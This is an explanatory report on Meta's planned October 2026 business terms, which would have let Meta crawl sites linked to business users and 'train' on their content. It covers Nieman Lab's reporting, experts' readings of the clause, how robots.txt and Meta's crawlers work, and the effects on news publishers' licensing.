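# Meta's October 2026 business terms: Nieman Lab's report on website scraping and the removal of the word "train"

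## Background: Meta's business terms, web crawlers and robots.txt

Meta Platforms, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has a contract with its business customers called the Commercial Terms. A replacement due to take effect on 30 October 2026 would have let Meta send automated software to websites connected with those customers and use what it collected. On 15 October, Nieman Lab reported that, according to three legal experts, Meta could use the text to argue that it is allowed to scrape news sites and train AI on their content. Meta called such reports false. On 17 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Removes AI Scraping Language From Commercial Terms* (2026), Meta removed the language the experts had pointed to, including the word "train". On 5 November, Tameez's *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (2026) reported that Meta had delayed the new terms indefinitely.

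Nieman Lab is an online publication of the Nieman Foundation for Journalism at Harvard. It covers digital journalism and publishing, and many of its readers work in newsrooms or run media companies.

### Meta's contracts and who falls under them

People accept Meta's *Terms of Service*, its general contract, by using Facebook or Messenger. Instagram has its own equivalent. The version of Meta's terms archived by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in platforms' terms, is dated 1 January 2025. Meta promises at least 30 days' notice before changing the *Terms of Service*, unless the law requires the change, and treats anyone who keeps using its products afterwards as bound by the new text.

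People and organisations that use Meta's products commercially must also agree to a second contract, the Commercial Terms. Commercial use includes buying ads, selling products, developing apps, using Meta's measurement services, and managing a group or Page (a public profile for an organisation) for a business. Under a clause that ConductAtlas archived, an agency that uses Meta's products for a client agrees to make sure the client follows the applicable terms too.

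Meta also has terms for particular products. The Self-Serve Ad Terms apply to anyone who uses Meta's self-serve tools to create or submit advertising. The Business Tools Terms cover the data that businesses send Meta from their own websites, for example through Pixel, a tool that reports visits and purchases. The Platform Terms apply to app developers.

A newspaper editor scrolling through Facebook at home is bound only by the Terms of Service. If the editor posts a story from the newspaper's Page, the Commercial Terms also apply, and if the editor pays to promote a subscription offer through the ad tools, so do the Self-Serve Ad Terms. Where the general contract conflicts with a more specific one, the specific one prevails. The Commercial Terms contain a matching rule for business use, which appears in ConductAtlas' *Commercial Terms govern over general Terms* (2026). A business therefore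 cannot rely on the Terms of Service where the Commercial Terms provide otherwise.

These are standard contracts, and most businesses accept them as written. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, noted in its *Investigation into Meta's use of data* (2023) that the Commercial Terms apply to all business users. It was concerned that advertisers had "little choice in practice but to agree" to Meta's terms, and that Meta could use their data to build products that competed with them. The CMA closed the case after Meta offered commitments, without deciding whether Meta had broken the law. The case was about advertising data rather than articles on a publisher's own website, so it is a precedent for little beyond the complaint about bargaining power.

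Meta's current Commercial Terms date from 6 March 2024. The licence reproduced in ConductAtlas' *IP license grant for commercial content* lets Meta use protected content that a business shares, posts or uploads on or in connection with Meta's products. If a newspaper posts a photograph with a link to a story, the licence covers the photograph but, on an ordinary reading, not the full article on the newspaper's own site.

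Kubicki (2026), in *Meta Commercial Terms allow AI crawling from Oct 30*, found no crawling clause in the 2024 Commercial Terms, but the Self-Serve Ad Terms of 22 August 2025 had one that let Meta crawl advertisers' domains and web addresses. According to Southern (2026), in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*, that permission extends to training and remains in force despite the pause. Ad buyers had therefore already granted Meta crawling rights, which the planned Commercial Terms widened to cover everyone with a business account (Southern, 2026, *Meta's New Terms Expand Crawling Rights Beyond Advertisers*).

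### Why news organisations have business accounts

That widening matters to the press because a news organisation can have a business account without advertising. Nieman Lab, quoted in Heer's *Meta's New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training* (2026), described business accounts as including those that manage pages and groups, run ads, send marketing messages or use Meta's business dashboard. Kubicki adds business use of an Instagram account, Messenger or a WhatsApp channel.

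*Meta's new terms let it crawl business websites to train AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that almost all news publishers have Meta business accounts. Publishers use these accounts to show readers their stories, and running a publisher's official Page is business use. Nieman Lab's own website links to a Facebook page.

### How a crawler works

A crawler is a program that visits web pages and follows the links on them. Like a browser, it requests each page from a web server and sends a user agent string, a line of text that identifies the program. One of Meta's crawlers, for example, uses the string "meta-externalagent/1.1".

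The server responds by sending the crawler a copy of the page. Software then extracts the useful parts, which might be the headline, the full text or a product's price, and adds any links to the queue of addresses to visit. The operator stores the results either in a cache (copies kept for quick reuse) or in an index (a searchable record of which pages contain what).

The crawler returns to pages in case they have changed, but much of this traffic is wasted. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found that more than half of bot crawling fetched pages that had not changed, according to PPC Land's *meta externalagent*.

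Strictly speaking, crawling means visiting web pages and scraping means copying their content. In the argument over Meta's terms, the two words are nearly interchangeable because people worry little about crawlers that don't keep what they visit.

### What the copies are for

The oldest use of web crawlers on social networks is the link preview. When someone pastes a link into a post, Meta's software fetches the page and shows its title, a short description and a thumbnail image. Publishers generally want this because a bare web address attracts fewer readers.

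A crawl can also collect product data for advertising. An advertising system can use the names, prices and pictures on a shop's pages to build ads or update existing ones. Meta defended the planned terms by saying the change was about reading product details from shopping sites.

Search and retrieval for AI answers is newer. The company keeps an index of web pages, and when a user asks a chatbot a question, software finds relevant pages and passes their text to the model, which uses it to write an answer. The answer can cite and link to the source, which may bring the publisher a visit, but the publisher may also lose a visit if the answer is enough for the reader.

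AI training works differently. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, software feeds text to the model, measures how badly it predicted each next piece of the text, and slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The software repeats this many times. The finished model does not look up the article when it answers a question, and the process does not include a link back to the publisher. Deleting the page does not remove the article's influence on the model.

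All of these uses can begin with the same request and the same stored copy. A publisher can see in its server logs that a program fetched an article, but not what happened to the article next. For that it has to rely on the operator's word, a contract or the law, which is why the word "train" in Meta's terms could cause so much trouble.

### Meta's named crawlers

Meta lists five crawlers in its developer documentation and gives a purpose for each. For two of them, it also gives an exception to robots.txt, the file a site owner uses to tell crawlers which parts of the site they may visit.

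| Crawler | Purpose, according to Meta | Does it follow robots.txt? |
|---|---|---|
| FacebookExternalHit | Fetches pages that people share on Meta's apps and builds link previews | Yes, but it might bypass the file for security or integrity checks |
| Meta-WebIndexer | Reads the web to improve search results in Meta AI, the company's assistant | Meta states no exception |
| Meta-ExternalAds | Crawls for uses such as improving advertising and other business-related products and services | Meta states no exception |
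| Meta-ExternalAgent | Crawls for uses such as training foundation AI models, or improving products by indexing content directly | Meta states no exception |
| Meta-ExternalFetcher | Fetches individual links at a user's request, and supports AI that navigates websites to complete tasks | It may bypass the file |

Two of these descriptions include the words "such as", which leave room for other uses. Meta's documentation also does not tie any of the five crawlers to a particular contract, so a publisher cannot tell from it which one would have scraped sites under the planned Commercial Terms. Meta-ExternalAds is the obvious candidate if Meta meant only advertising and business products. Publishers worried about training would want to block Meta-ExternalAgent.

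PPC Land, a digital marketing trade publication, objects that Meta-ExternalAgent combines training and indexing under one name, so a publisher cannot ask to appear in Meta AI's answers but stay out of the training data. Google and OpenAI, by contrast, use separate names for search and training. The objection is partly right. A publisher can block Meta-ExternalAgent and still allow Meta-WebIndexer, which Meta says helps it cite and link to the publisher's content in Meta AI. But blocking Meta-ExternalAgent also stops whatever indexing it does, and Meta does not say which of its products depend on that indexing.

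Meta's crawler Meta-ExternalAgent appeared in July 2024, when Cloudflare measured it at 0.9% of AI crawling. A year later its share was 7.5%. In crawl logs that PPC Land cites, Meta-WebIndexer grew much faster, from about 2.2% of tracked AI crawler requests in mid-July 2026 to a peak of 37.8% on 9 August.

### What robots.txt can and cannot do

A site owner places robots.txt at the root of the domain, where any person or program can read it. Two lines are enough to turn one crawler away. AI Crawler Check, a small reference site, gives this version for Meta's training crawler:

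```
User-agent: meta-externalagent
Disallow: /
```

The first line names the crawler. The second lists what it should stay out of, and the single slash stands for the whole site. An owner who wants to protect only part of the site can replace the slash with a path such as /archive/. The rule applies only to that crawler, so the other four need their own rules. Meta asks owners to allow up to 24 hours for a change to take effect, because its crawlers may use a stored copy of the file.

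A robots.txt file is a request and can't stop a program from fetching a page. It works when the crawler's operator has built software that reads the file and complies. An owner who wants to block crawlers has to configure the server to refuse certain visitors, put the content behind a login, or pay a company such as Cloudflare to filter the traffic. Even then, identifying Meta's crawlers is a nuisance, because any program can send Meta's user agent string. According to PPC Land, Meta publishes no downloadable list of its crawlers' IP addresses, so owners have to look up each visiting address to check that it belongs to Meta's network.

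A robots.txt rule that a newspaper adds in 2026 also does not affect anything Meta copied in 2024. Site owners cannot use these rules to allow a crawler for one purpose and block it for another. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, is drafting a vocabulary that separates AI training from search, but several sections of its August 2026 draft still lacked consensus.

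How far Meta complies in practice is disputed. Internal documents that the news outlet Drop Site News obtained in August 2025 described Meta harvesting about 6 million websites, and one of its tools allegedly got around sites' protections. TollBit, which measures AI traffic, found that 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses that site owners had disallowed. That figure covers all such fetchers, including those that act for a user and openly claim an exemption, so it is weak evidence about Meta's training crawler. The leaked documents concern Meta more directly, but their claims remain allegations.

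Blocking crawlers can also hurt publishers. A publisher that blocks FacebookExternalHit spoils its own link previews, and PPC Land cites a figure that publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost roughly 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. Some large publishers have instead sold access. In December 2025, Meta signed AI licensing agreements with CNN, Fox News, the USA Today Network and Le Monde Group, among others, on undisclosed payment terms.

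A robots.txt rule's legal force is separate from its technical effect. A publisher could have the two lines above on its website but also have a contract with Meta, through its Facebook Page, that authorises the crawling. Heer noticed this on the day Nieman Lab's report came out and concluded that the new terms appeared to override the opt-outs.

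## What Nieman Lab reported on 15 October 2026

Heer was commenting on an article by Andrew Deck and Hanaa' Tameez, *Meta's new commercial terms will allow the scraping of news sites, legal experts say*. It was the first of eight articles Nieman Lab published on the terms by 5 November. Tameez lists them all in the last one.

Deck and Tameez worked from a preview of the new Commercial Terms that Meta had posted publicly on Facebook's legal pages. They asked three legal experts to review it and sent Meta a list of questions.

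Bot Mutiny identifies the experts as James Grimmelmann, a professor of digital and information law at Cornell Law School; Benjamin Sobel, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin; and Matt Topic, a media and intellectual property attorney at Loevy & Loevy. All three work in the United States, and the legal ideas they raised are American, including fair use, a copyright defence that allows some copying without permission. The article is therefore a weaker guide for publishers in Paris or Oslo, although Meta's business terms apply to them too.

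Deck and Tameez disclosed that their employer, Nieman Lab, has a Meta business account, so the terms would have applied to it.

### What was in the text

Under the preview, anyone with a business account authorised Meta to send automated software to websites connected with the business and collect their content. The next sentence listed what Meta could do with that content, and the list included the verb "train". Business accounts had no way to opt out before 30 October. Meta told those who disagreed to stop using its products for business.

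The technology news site Ars Technica pointed out the next day that neither sentence mentioned AI, and that readers had inferred it from a single use of "train" and from the references to automated scraping. Slashdot's *Meta May Use Sweeping New Commercial TOS to Avoid Millions* (2026) reproduces the passage.

Deck and Tameez also cited Meta's Terms of Service, which include "AI at Meta" in the definition of Meta's products. So if Meta may use a website's content to train its products, it may use that content to train AI.

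The wording supports that reasoning, because nothing in the sentence limited "train" to advertising. Companies also train the models that decide which ad to show to whom, and Meta might have had only those in mind. But a company in a dispute can rely on what its contract permits, even if the drafters meant something narrower.

### What the experts inferred

Deck and Tameez's main sentence was more cautious than their headline. In the passage that Heer quotes, they wrote that the new terms "could be used to argue" that Meta can scrape news sites and train its AI products on the content. This wording leaves open whether Meta would make that argument and whether a court would accept it. The headline states that the terms allow the scraping, with only "legal experts say" as a qualification.

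Grimmelmann was firmer than the reporters, saying the text "clearly represents permission to Meta to train AI" on any content from publishers' sites. He added that Meta could "possibly" also deploy some of the content, even to compete with the publishers.

The difference between "clearly" and "possibly" matters because training and deployment harm publishers in different ways. Training changes a model's parameters, and the harm to any one newspaper is hard to trace. If Meta deploys the content, its chatbot could answer a question about last night's council meeting with facts from the local paper's story, and the paper could lose readers to the chatbot.

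Grimmelmann also pointed to the permission to create "test credentials". He said it would technically let Meta "sign up as a fake user" and read articles behind a registration wall, which requires visitors to open a free account.

According to The Verge, a technology news site whose story Bot Mutiny summarises, Grimmelmann and Nieman Lab also read the language as an attempt to override blocking instructions in robots.txt. Heer drew the same conclusion.

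The other two experts spoke more about the form of the permission than its scope. Topic called it "a remarkable provision to bury" in terms of service. He was unsure whether a court would enforce it, but advised publishers to assume one would. Sobel compared the arrangement to tying, the competition law term for when a company requires customers to accept something else to get access to a product.

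The experts also cautioned that any AI training on the content would still depend on unsettled questions of fair use. This is slightly at odds with Grimmelmann's "clearly", since a company with valid permission does not need a fair use defence. The two views are consistent if the permission itself is in doubt, because Meta would have to rely on fair use if a court refused to enforce it.

### What nobody had shown

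The new terms were not yet in force on 15 October, so Meta could not have scraped any pages under them or trained a model on the scraped content. Three days later, Bot Mutiny reviewed the coverage and found nothing about what content, if any, Meta had collected from publishers under the clause.

The article did not establish Meta's motive either. The wording is consistent with a company quietly seeking free training data, but also with lawyers who needed permission to read product pages for ads and worded that permission as broadly as they could, as is common in standard contracts.

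Meta was already known to crawl news sites. Deck and Tameez had found a planned change in its legal position. The same crawler could fetch the same article on 29 October and again on 31 October, but Meta could point to the publisher's agreement under the new terms only for the second visit.

### The questions Meta did not answer

Meta declined to answer Nieman Lab's questions, including whether the test credentials would be used to bypass paywalls. Software can easily register for a free account with an email address, but getting past a paywall takes a subscription or some way around the payment system. If the clause covered paywalled articles, Meta would be taking articles for free that subscribers pay to read.

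A week later Meta still had not said whether the terms applied to paywalled content, according to News/Media Alliance's *An Open Letter to Mark Zuckerberg* (2026). The alliance is a trade body that represents more than 2,000 US publishers, so it had an interest in pressing the point. But Meta could have settled the worry with one word, and its silence made the broad reading of the terms more credible.

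Instead of answering Nieman Lab's questions, a Meta spokesperson sent an email saying that the update only combined crawling language from several older sets of terms. He wrote that it would not change how Meta crawls publishers' sites, and that site owners could still manage access through robots.txt. According to Ars Technica, Meta told Nieman Lab it had no plans to use the terms as a legal basis for ignoring robots.txt instructions that block scraping on news sites.

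These assurances deserve some weight because they are specific and public, and breaking them would damage Meta's reputation. But they describe what Meta was doing and planning in October 2026, while the experts were describing what the contract would let it do, so both accounts can be true. Meta could also change its plans without the other party's consent. A publisher that later complained would find a broad permission in the contract and the assurance only in a press email.

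### What Meta was already paying for

The article alarmed publishers partly because Meta had been buying what the new terms appeared to give it for nothing.

Meta resumed paying for news fairly recently. It had closed Facebook's News tab and, in 2022, stopped paying publishers, according to *Meta signs commercial AI data agreements with publishers*. In October 2024 it signed its first news deal of the AI era, a multi-year agreement with the news agency Reuters. Fischer (2024), in *Meta strikes multi-year AI deal with Reuters*, reported that Meta would use Reuters content to answer questions about news and current events in Meta AI.

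By September 2025, Meta wanted to license articles from Axel Springer, News Corp and Fox Corp, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Meta to Mine Media for More "AI" Training Data* (Muldowney and Bender, 2025). Between them, the three companies own Politico, Business Insider, the New York Post, Fox News and the Journal itself. Muldowney and Bender describe the purpose as AI training and object that the journalists who wrote the articles would have no say.

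The agreements that followed in December 2025 also covered Fox Sports, People, the Daily Caller and the Washington Examiner, according to *Meta reaches AI deals with CNN, Fox News, other media outlets*. Meta AI draws on these publishers' current news and shows links to their sites. In July 2026 the conservative broadcaster Newsmax sold Meta access to its archive and new stories. According to MediaPost's *Meta Forges AI Content Deal With Newsmax* (2026), that deal expressly covers training, though of Meta's AI search and discovery tools.

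Meta and the publishers did not disclose the financial terms of their December 2025 agreements. Ars Technica suggested only that news publishers "could perhaps charge Meta millions" for continual access to their articles for training. A regional newspaper could not use that guess about the size of the market to work out the price of its own archive.

In *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War*, the US advocacy group Public Knowledge distinguishes three things publishers sell: access to their articles (often including paywalled ones), permission to train models on them, and permission to use them in a model's answers. The group notes that outsiders often can't tell which of these a given contract covers.

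Meta's planned terms overlapped with all of them. The crawling clause gave Meta access, the word "train" gave it permission to train, and Grimmelmann thought Meta could possibly use the content in its own products too. The two sentences did not require Meta to pay, or to link back to the publisher as it does under the December deals.

### How a free permission would weaken a publisher's bargaining position

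The price of a licence depends on what each side can do without one. Suppose that a publisher's archive is worth $5 million to Meta, and that scraping it without permission would cost Meta an expected $3 million in legal fees and damages (both figures are invented). Meta would then pay at most $3 million for a licence, because above that price scraping would be cheaper. If a clause in the Commercial Terms cuts the expected legal cost to $500,000, the most Meta would pay also falls to $500,000, even though the archive is still worth $5 million to it.

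In this example the price does not fall to zero, because a court might not enforce the clause. Topic's uncertainty on that point therefore affects the price. Even a permission that might not hold up in court would make Meta less afraid of a lawsuit, which would weaken publishers' position in their next negotiation.

The new terms would also worsen a publisher's alternative to a deal with Meta. Without them, a publisher that dislikes Meta's offer can refuse it, block the crawlers and consider suing, and still keep its Facebook Page. Under the new terms, it could withdraw its permission only by stopping its business use of Meta's products. The News/Media Alliance wrote that this meant "forfeiting access to Meta's massive audience", and warned that Meta could "simply snatch that content for free". The alliance was lobbying for its members, but its reasoning is consistent with ordinary bargaining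 theory.

Ars Technica argued that Meta stood to gain whichever way the courts decided on fair use, an issue that news organisations are fighting over with OpenAI. If judges hold that AI companies need permission to train on news, publishers can charge for it, but Meta would already have permission from everyone with a business account. If judges hold that training is fair use, publishers can no longer sell permission to train, but they can still sell access as long as they can keep crawlers out. News organisations feared that Meta would then change its stance and use the terms to override robots.txt, which would leave them unable to sell access to Meta.

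The permission's effect on publishers depended largely on whether Meta kept obeying robots.txt, as the spokesperson promised. If it did, a publisher that blocked the training crawler would keep its articles out of the crawler's reach and could still sell access to them, so the permission would do publishers little harm in practice. If Meta stopped obeying it, the publisher would have to enforce the block by technical means while bound by a contract that authorised the crawling.

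Small publishers had less to lose immediately than a company such as Newsmax, whose contract with Meta would eventually come up for renewal. Most small publishers had no licence with Meta, so the terms threatened possible future sales. Public Knowledge reports that the largest publishers do much of the licensing but that a growing number of small ones are signing deals. Those small publishers would have entered the market just as Meta, one of its richest buyers, gained a reason not to pay.

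Even so, a free permission would not have replaced everything that Meta buys. A crawler must keep revisiting a site to find new stories and may fail at a paywall, while a licence can provide for direct and prompt delivery. Meta also kept buying after it shelved the terms. On 30 November, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reported a multi-year agreement with the publisher of Vogue and The New Yorker, which Condé Nast's former chief executive Roger Lynch had disclosed. The report does not show whether Meta would have paid Condé Nast the same amount, or anything, if the October terms had been in force.

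## The original clause, part by part

The disputed passage consists of the crawling clause and a second sentence (the "use sentence") that lists what Meta may do with the content. It is in Section 1 of the planned Commercial Terms, a section Meta renamed from "Licences" to "Licences and rights you provide Meta". Rijo compared the UK edition with the March 2024 terms and found that Meta had kept most of the older document word for word. The US wording, which Bot Mutiny reproduces, differs from the UK wording only in spelling and commas.

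### Who gives the permission

The crawling clause begins "You authorise us". "You" means anyone who uses a Meta product for business or commercial purposes. Heaton (2026) points out in *Your Facebook page now comes with a licence to your website* that the definition applies "regardless of the entity type". A charity or one-person newsletter with a Page is therefore a business user. Neither would have to sign anything, because Meta would treat continued business use after 30 October as agreement.

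The permission comes from the account holder, who may not control the website. In a newsroom, a social media editor might run the Facebook Page while a licensing manager negotiates with AI companies. By continuing to post, the editor could give Meta the permission that the licensing manager was trying to sell to the company.

According to Mean CEO's *Meta's New Business Terms Let It Crawl Your Website and Train AI*, a post on a blog for startup founders, the new terms let businesses opt out only of the arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Meta could have offered the same choice for crawling.

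### Who may crawl, and with what

The clause gives permission to Meta "or any entity acting on our behalf", which would include a contractor that Meta hires to collect web pages. The sentence about using the content mentions only Meta, so a contractor could not rely on it to keep the content for its own products.

Contractors matter because site owners use robots.txt to block crawlers by name, and a contractor's crawler could use a name that a newspaper hasn't listed. The clause does not require the software to identify itself or Meta to disclose whom it has hired. Nobody has shown that Meta planned to crawl this way, but its assurance that site owners can use robots.txt is less useful if they don't know which names to block.

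The clause refers to "automated software (such as web scrapers, bots, robots, spiders, crawlers and user agents)". The listed terms are only examples, and most of them mean nearly the same thing. The exception is "user agents", which in web standards means any programs that act for a person online. That includes ordinary browsers and could include AI agents that shop or book on someone's behalf.

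McKay (2026, *Meta to Literally Every Business User*) suspects that Meta had such agents in mind. Meta is promoting its Muse agent to small businesses, and McKay suggests that Meta could index business sites for Muse to navigate or train Muse on how real businesses lay them out. This is speculation, but it would explain why a company that already crawls the web on a huge scale wanted permission to log in. Link previews and most shopping ads don't require getting through login pages, but an agent that completes tasks on websites does.

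### What the software may do

Meta's software may "access, index, cache, analyse, collect, retrieve or crawl" the sites. Accessing and crawling get the software to a page, while retrieving, collecting, caching and indexing let Meta copy and store it. "Analyse" is the vaguest verb and could cover anything from reading a price to sorting ten years of court reports by subject.

Meta may also "periodically pull updates", which Rijo reads as a recurring crawl rather than a single visit. This would hurt a newspaper more than a furniture shop. The shop's updates are mostly new prices and stock levels, which it wants Meta to have so that its ads are accurate. But a newspaper publishes news, so ongoing permission to fetch its updates would give Meta something close to a free news feed.

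The clause does not limit how often the software may return or require Meta to delete its copies if the business closes its account. As Mean CEO notes, the new terms also do not mention robots.txt. A short provision requiring Meta to follow each site's robots.txt file would have put the company's public assurance into the contract.

### Which websites the words reach

The software may visit "domains, web pages or URLs (and any content available through them)" that meet either of two conditions. The first is that they are "associated with your products or services".

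That condition depends on a connection and does not mention ownership. The terms do not define "associated", and Rijo observes that a retailer could read the phrase as covering only its product pages, while a publisher could read it as covering its entire site. A shop's website also has pages that are not about products, such as job adverts and a history of the firm, whereas nearly every page on a newspaper's website is the product. Meta said the change was about product details on shopping sites, but the same words would cover far more of a news site than of a shop's.

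Because ownership does not matter, the phrase can also cover sites that the business does not run. Stephen Beale, founder and editor of The Steampunk Explorer, spotted the new terms through a notice in Meta's business dashboard on 2 October, two weeks before Nieman Lab's report. He compared the old and new texts and published the clause on 14 October. According to Mean CEO, a lawyer told Beale that the clause, if read broadly, might extend to the music, videos and e-books that creators sell on sites such as Amazon and Bandcamp, but that a narrower reading was possible. The narrower reading seems more natural, since a musician with a Facebook Page has no say over who may crawl Bandcamp, but nothing in the phrase excludes the broad one.

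The second condition covers pages "made available through your or users' use of Meta Company Products and services". Rijo points out that the condition is not limited to the business's own domains, and that the text does not explain how a business could give permission for a site it does not operate.

The phrase also does not limit "users" to people who visit the business's own Page. Taken literally, it would mean that a single florist with a Facebook Page authorises Meta to crawl every web page that anyone has ever linked to on Facebook. The florist cannot give that permission, because accepting Meta's terms does not bind site owners who have no contract with Meta.

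The second condition has more effect on site owners who have business accounts. They would agree that Meta may crawl any of their pages that someone links to on Meta's products, even a page unrelated to what they sell. If a bakery's website had a forgotten page of the owner's family photographs, the clause would cover that page once someone linked to it on a Meta product.

A lawyer might well write about pages made available through "users' use" of Meta's products just to cover link previews. But the sentence about use applies to the same pages, so a permission that might have begun with preview images also covers training.

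### A local newspaper's websites

Suppose a fictional weekly newspaper, the Harbour Gazette, has a Facebook Page and a news site. It sells subscriptions through a shop on a separate domain and keeps its old issues in an archive on a third domain. Readers comment under its Facebook posts, often with links to other people's websites.

| Site | Do the words reach it? | Can the Gazette give the permission? |
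|---|---|---|
| The news site | Yes. Its articles are the Gazette's product | Yes, for its own articles |
| The subscription shop | Yes. It sells the Gazette's product | Yes |
| The archive | Very probably. Old issues are products too, and the separate domain makes no difference | Yes, if the Gazette owns the archive |
| A rival newspaper's article that a reader links to | Yes, under the second condition | No. Only the rival can |
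| A retired teacher's local history blog that a reader links to | Yes, under the second condition | No. Only the teacher can |

The Facebook Page itself needs no crawling clause, because the licence in the 2024 terms already covers what the Gazette posts there.

The subscription shop best fits Meta's account of the change. It has prices and offers that the Gazette may want Meta to read for an ad. It would also be the least useful of the sites to Meta as a source of training data.

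The archive, by contrast, contains decades of edited local reporting that may not exist anywhere else online, and the Gazette would have little reason to show it in an ad. If the Gazette ever sold an AI licence, the archive might be its most valuable asset. The clause would still cover the archive if it were on a separate domain, because the test is association with the Gazette's products. If a county library had scanned and hosted the old issues, the clause would arguably still cover them, although only the library would be entitled to let crawlers in.

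The rival newspaper almost certainly has its own Facebook Page. If so, its acceptance of the terms would cover its site, and the reader's link would add nothing. The wording also includes the teacher's blog, for which the Gazette cannot grant permission. If the teacher has no business account, Meta's only contract mentioning the blog would be with the Gazette, not the teacher.

The Gazette does not own everything on its own news site, which includes match reports from a news agency, pictures by freelance photographers and letters from readers. The clause covers "any content available through" the site and makes no exception for material that others own. The agency might sell AI licences itself, as Reuters does to Meta, and would object to the Gazette giving its copy away.

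### What Meta may do with the content

The use sentence allows Meta to use content from these sites to "provide, develop, improve, research, train and maintain the integrity of" its products. These six purposes would affect the Gazette in different ways.

Providing a product means running it for users, so "provide" could cover showing a passage from the Gazette in an answer from Meta AI. That word is the best textual basis for Grimmelmann's view that Meta could possibly use publishers' content to compete with them. Developing means building new products, and improving means changing existing ones. Research does not have to lead to a product. Maintaining integrity is Meta's usual term for fighting scams, spam and fake accounts, and few publishers would object if Meta read their pages for that.

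"Train" attracted attention because it has a specific meaning in machine learning. Meta also added a sentence to Section 1 about content that businesses post on its platforms, with an almost identical list that lacks "train". As Rijo quotes it, Meta may use that content to "provide, develop, improve, research and maintain" its products. The omission does not rule out training on posted content, since the list begins with "including" and refers to Meta's other terms. But it does suggest that Meta's lawyers did not put "train" into every such list as a stock word. They either chose it for crawled content or copied it from an older document about crawling.

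The products are "the Meta Company Products, services and features provided under these Commercial Terms", or under any supplemental terms that apply. News reports concentrated on the first half of that phrase, and both Heaton's and Mean CEO's quotations stop at "Meta Company Products". Meta's best textual argument for a narrow reading is in the second half. If "provided under these Commercial Terms" describes the whole list, Meta may use the content only for products it supplies to businesses. If those words describe only "services and features", Meta may use it for all its products, including AI at Meta.

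The broad reading is a little stronger, because "Meta Company Products" is a defined term, and drafters do not usually define a term and then narrow it with a phrase at the end of a list. The narrow reading would also help publishers less than it seems to, because the Commercial Terms apply to every business use of Meta's products, and Meta supplies AI tools to businesses. On either reading, Meta could argue that the sentence allows it to train Muse on the Gazette's articles if it offers Muse to businesses under those terms.

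The sentence also refers to "any content from such domains", without limiting this to content collected under the new clause. Meta could therefore argue that the permission covers copies it already had. A publisher that blocked Meta's training crawler in 2025 but accepted the terms in 2026 might then have approved the use of articles that Meta copied in 2024. A court might reject this argument, since the two sentences appear together and the second plainly follows from the first. Adding "collected under this section" would have removed the ambiguity.

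### Test credentials

The crawling clause lets Meta "create test credentials" to reach content. In software development, test credentials are a dummy login, such as one a shop might give an outside developer to try the checkout without buying anything. The site's owner normally issues the login and knows who is using it. Under Meta's clause, Meta would create the login and would not have to tell the owner.

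That is why Grimmelmann said Meta could technically sign up as a fake user. The Gazette would see a new reader with an email address and a password, and could not easily tell that the reader was a program.

Meta might have wanted this for ordinary commercial reasons. Some shops show prices only to registered customers, and an advertising system that cannot log in will miss those prices or get them wrong. Meta may also want to check that the page behind an ad works for account holders. Both purposes fit its explanation about shopping sites, but neither appears in the clause, which applies equally to a newspaper's registration page.

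How much Meta could read with such a login depends on the kind of barrier:

- **A registration wall** requires only new credentials, so the clause covers this case squarely.
- **A metered paywall** gives each reader a few free articles a month. The clause speaks of "credentials" in the plural and sets no maximum, so Meta's software could in theory open a new account whenever the allowance ran out.
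- **A hard paywall** asks for payment before the first article. "Create test credentials" is an odd way to describe buying a subscription or defeating a payment system.

The wording therefore gives Meta a weak basis for getting past a hard paywall, but it does not exclude paywalled articles from the permission. A subscriber-only story is still content "available through" its web address, at least to someone with the right login. If Meta's software reached the story some other way, such as through a free trial, the sentence about use would apply to it as it would to any other page. Meta declined to answer Nieman Lab's question about paywalls, so publishers had only this wording to go by.

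Fake accounts would also cause problems unrelated to AI training. Newspapers count registered readers when they sell advertising and decide whom to offer a subscription, and accounts run by software would distort both. A login may also give access to areas such as a members' forum, where readers talk to one another and may not expect Meta to be reading.

### Did Meta only consolidate older terms?

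Meta's main defence was that the update only combined crawling language from older terms. Its spokesperson named one example, the terms for generative AI in ads. Beale had already asked Meta to show where the earlier language was. According to Mean CEO, he was still waiting for an answer after three emails.

The older contracts make it possible to check the claim without Meta's help.

| Contract | Sites or pages that Meta may crawl | Terms of the permission |
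|---|---|---|
| Commercial Terms, March 2024 | None | No crawling clause |
| Ad Creative Generative AI Terms, 2024 | Addresses that advertisers supply with their ads | Only "in connection with your ads", with no mention of training |
| Self-Serve Ad Terms, August 2025 | Advertisers' domains and web addresses | Includes training |
| Planned Commercial Terms, October 2026 | Sites associated with any business user's products, and pages made available through use of Meta's products | Includes training and test credentials |

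The clearest gap is in the first row, where Rijo found nothing resembling the new paragraph in the 2024 Commercial Terms. Those terms were still in place when ConductAtlas captured them on 6 October 2026. So if a business used Meta's products but never advertised, its main commercial contract with Meta gave no permission for crawling.

The generative AI terms, the only example Meta's spokesperson named, do contain language about crawling. They apply when an advertiser uses Meta's AI tools to make an ad. The advertiser supplies a web address, and the software reads the page to write the text or create an image. Mean CEO found that the permission covers only this use. It is much narrower than the new clause, since the advertiser picks the page and knows why Meta is reading it.

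Meta had also written narrow crawler provisions for other groups. *Updating our Platform Terms and Developer Policies* (Savera, 2024) announced that app developers must keep their privacy policies accessible to Meta's crawlers from February 2025. That rule covers one document, which developers have to make public anyway.

The August 2025 Self-Serve Ad Terms support Meta's claim best. Southern compared the old and new terms for the trade publication Search Engine Journal and noted that ad buyers had already granted Meta crawling rights. Southern's November article adds that those rights extend to training. The word "train" may also have come from the ad terms, since a lawyer merging several documents could have copied it into the Commercial Terms.

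For some publishers, the change was smaller than the first headlines suggested. If the Gazette had used Meta's ad tools to promote a subscription offer in September 2025, it would already have let Meta crawl its domains and train on the content. The October 2026 text would still have added the pages that other users link to, and perhaps sites the Gazette does not own. A newspaper that had a Page but bought no ads would have gone from granting no crawling rights to granting all of them.

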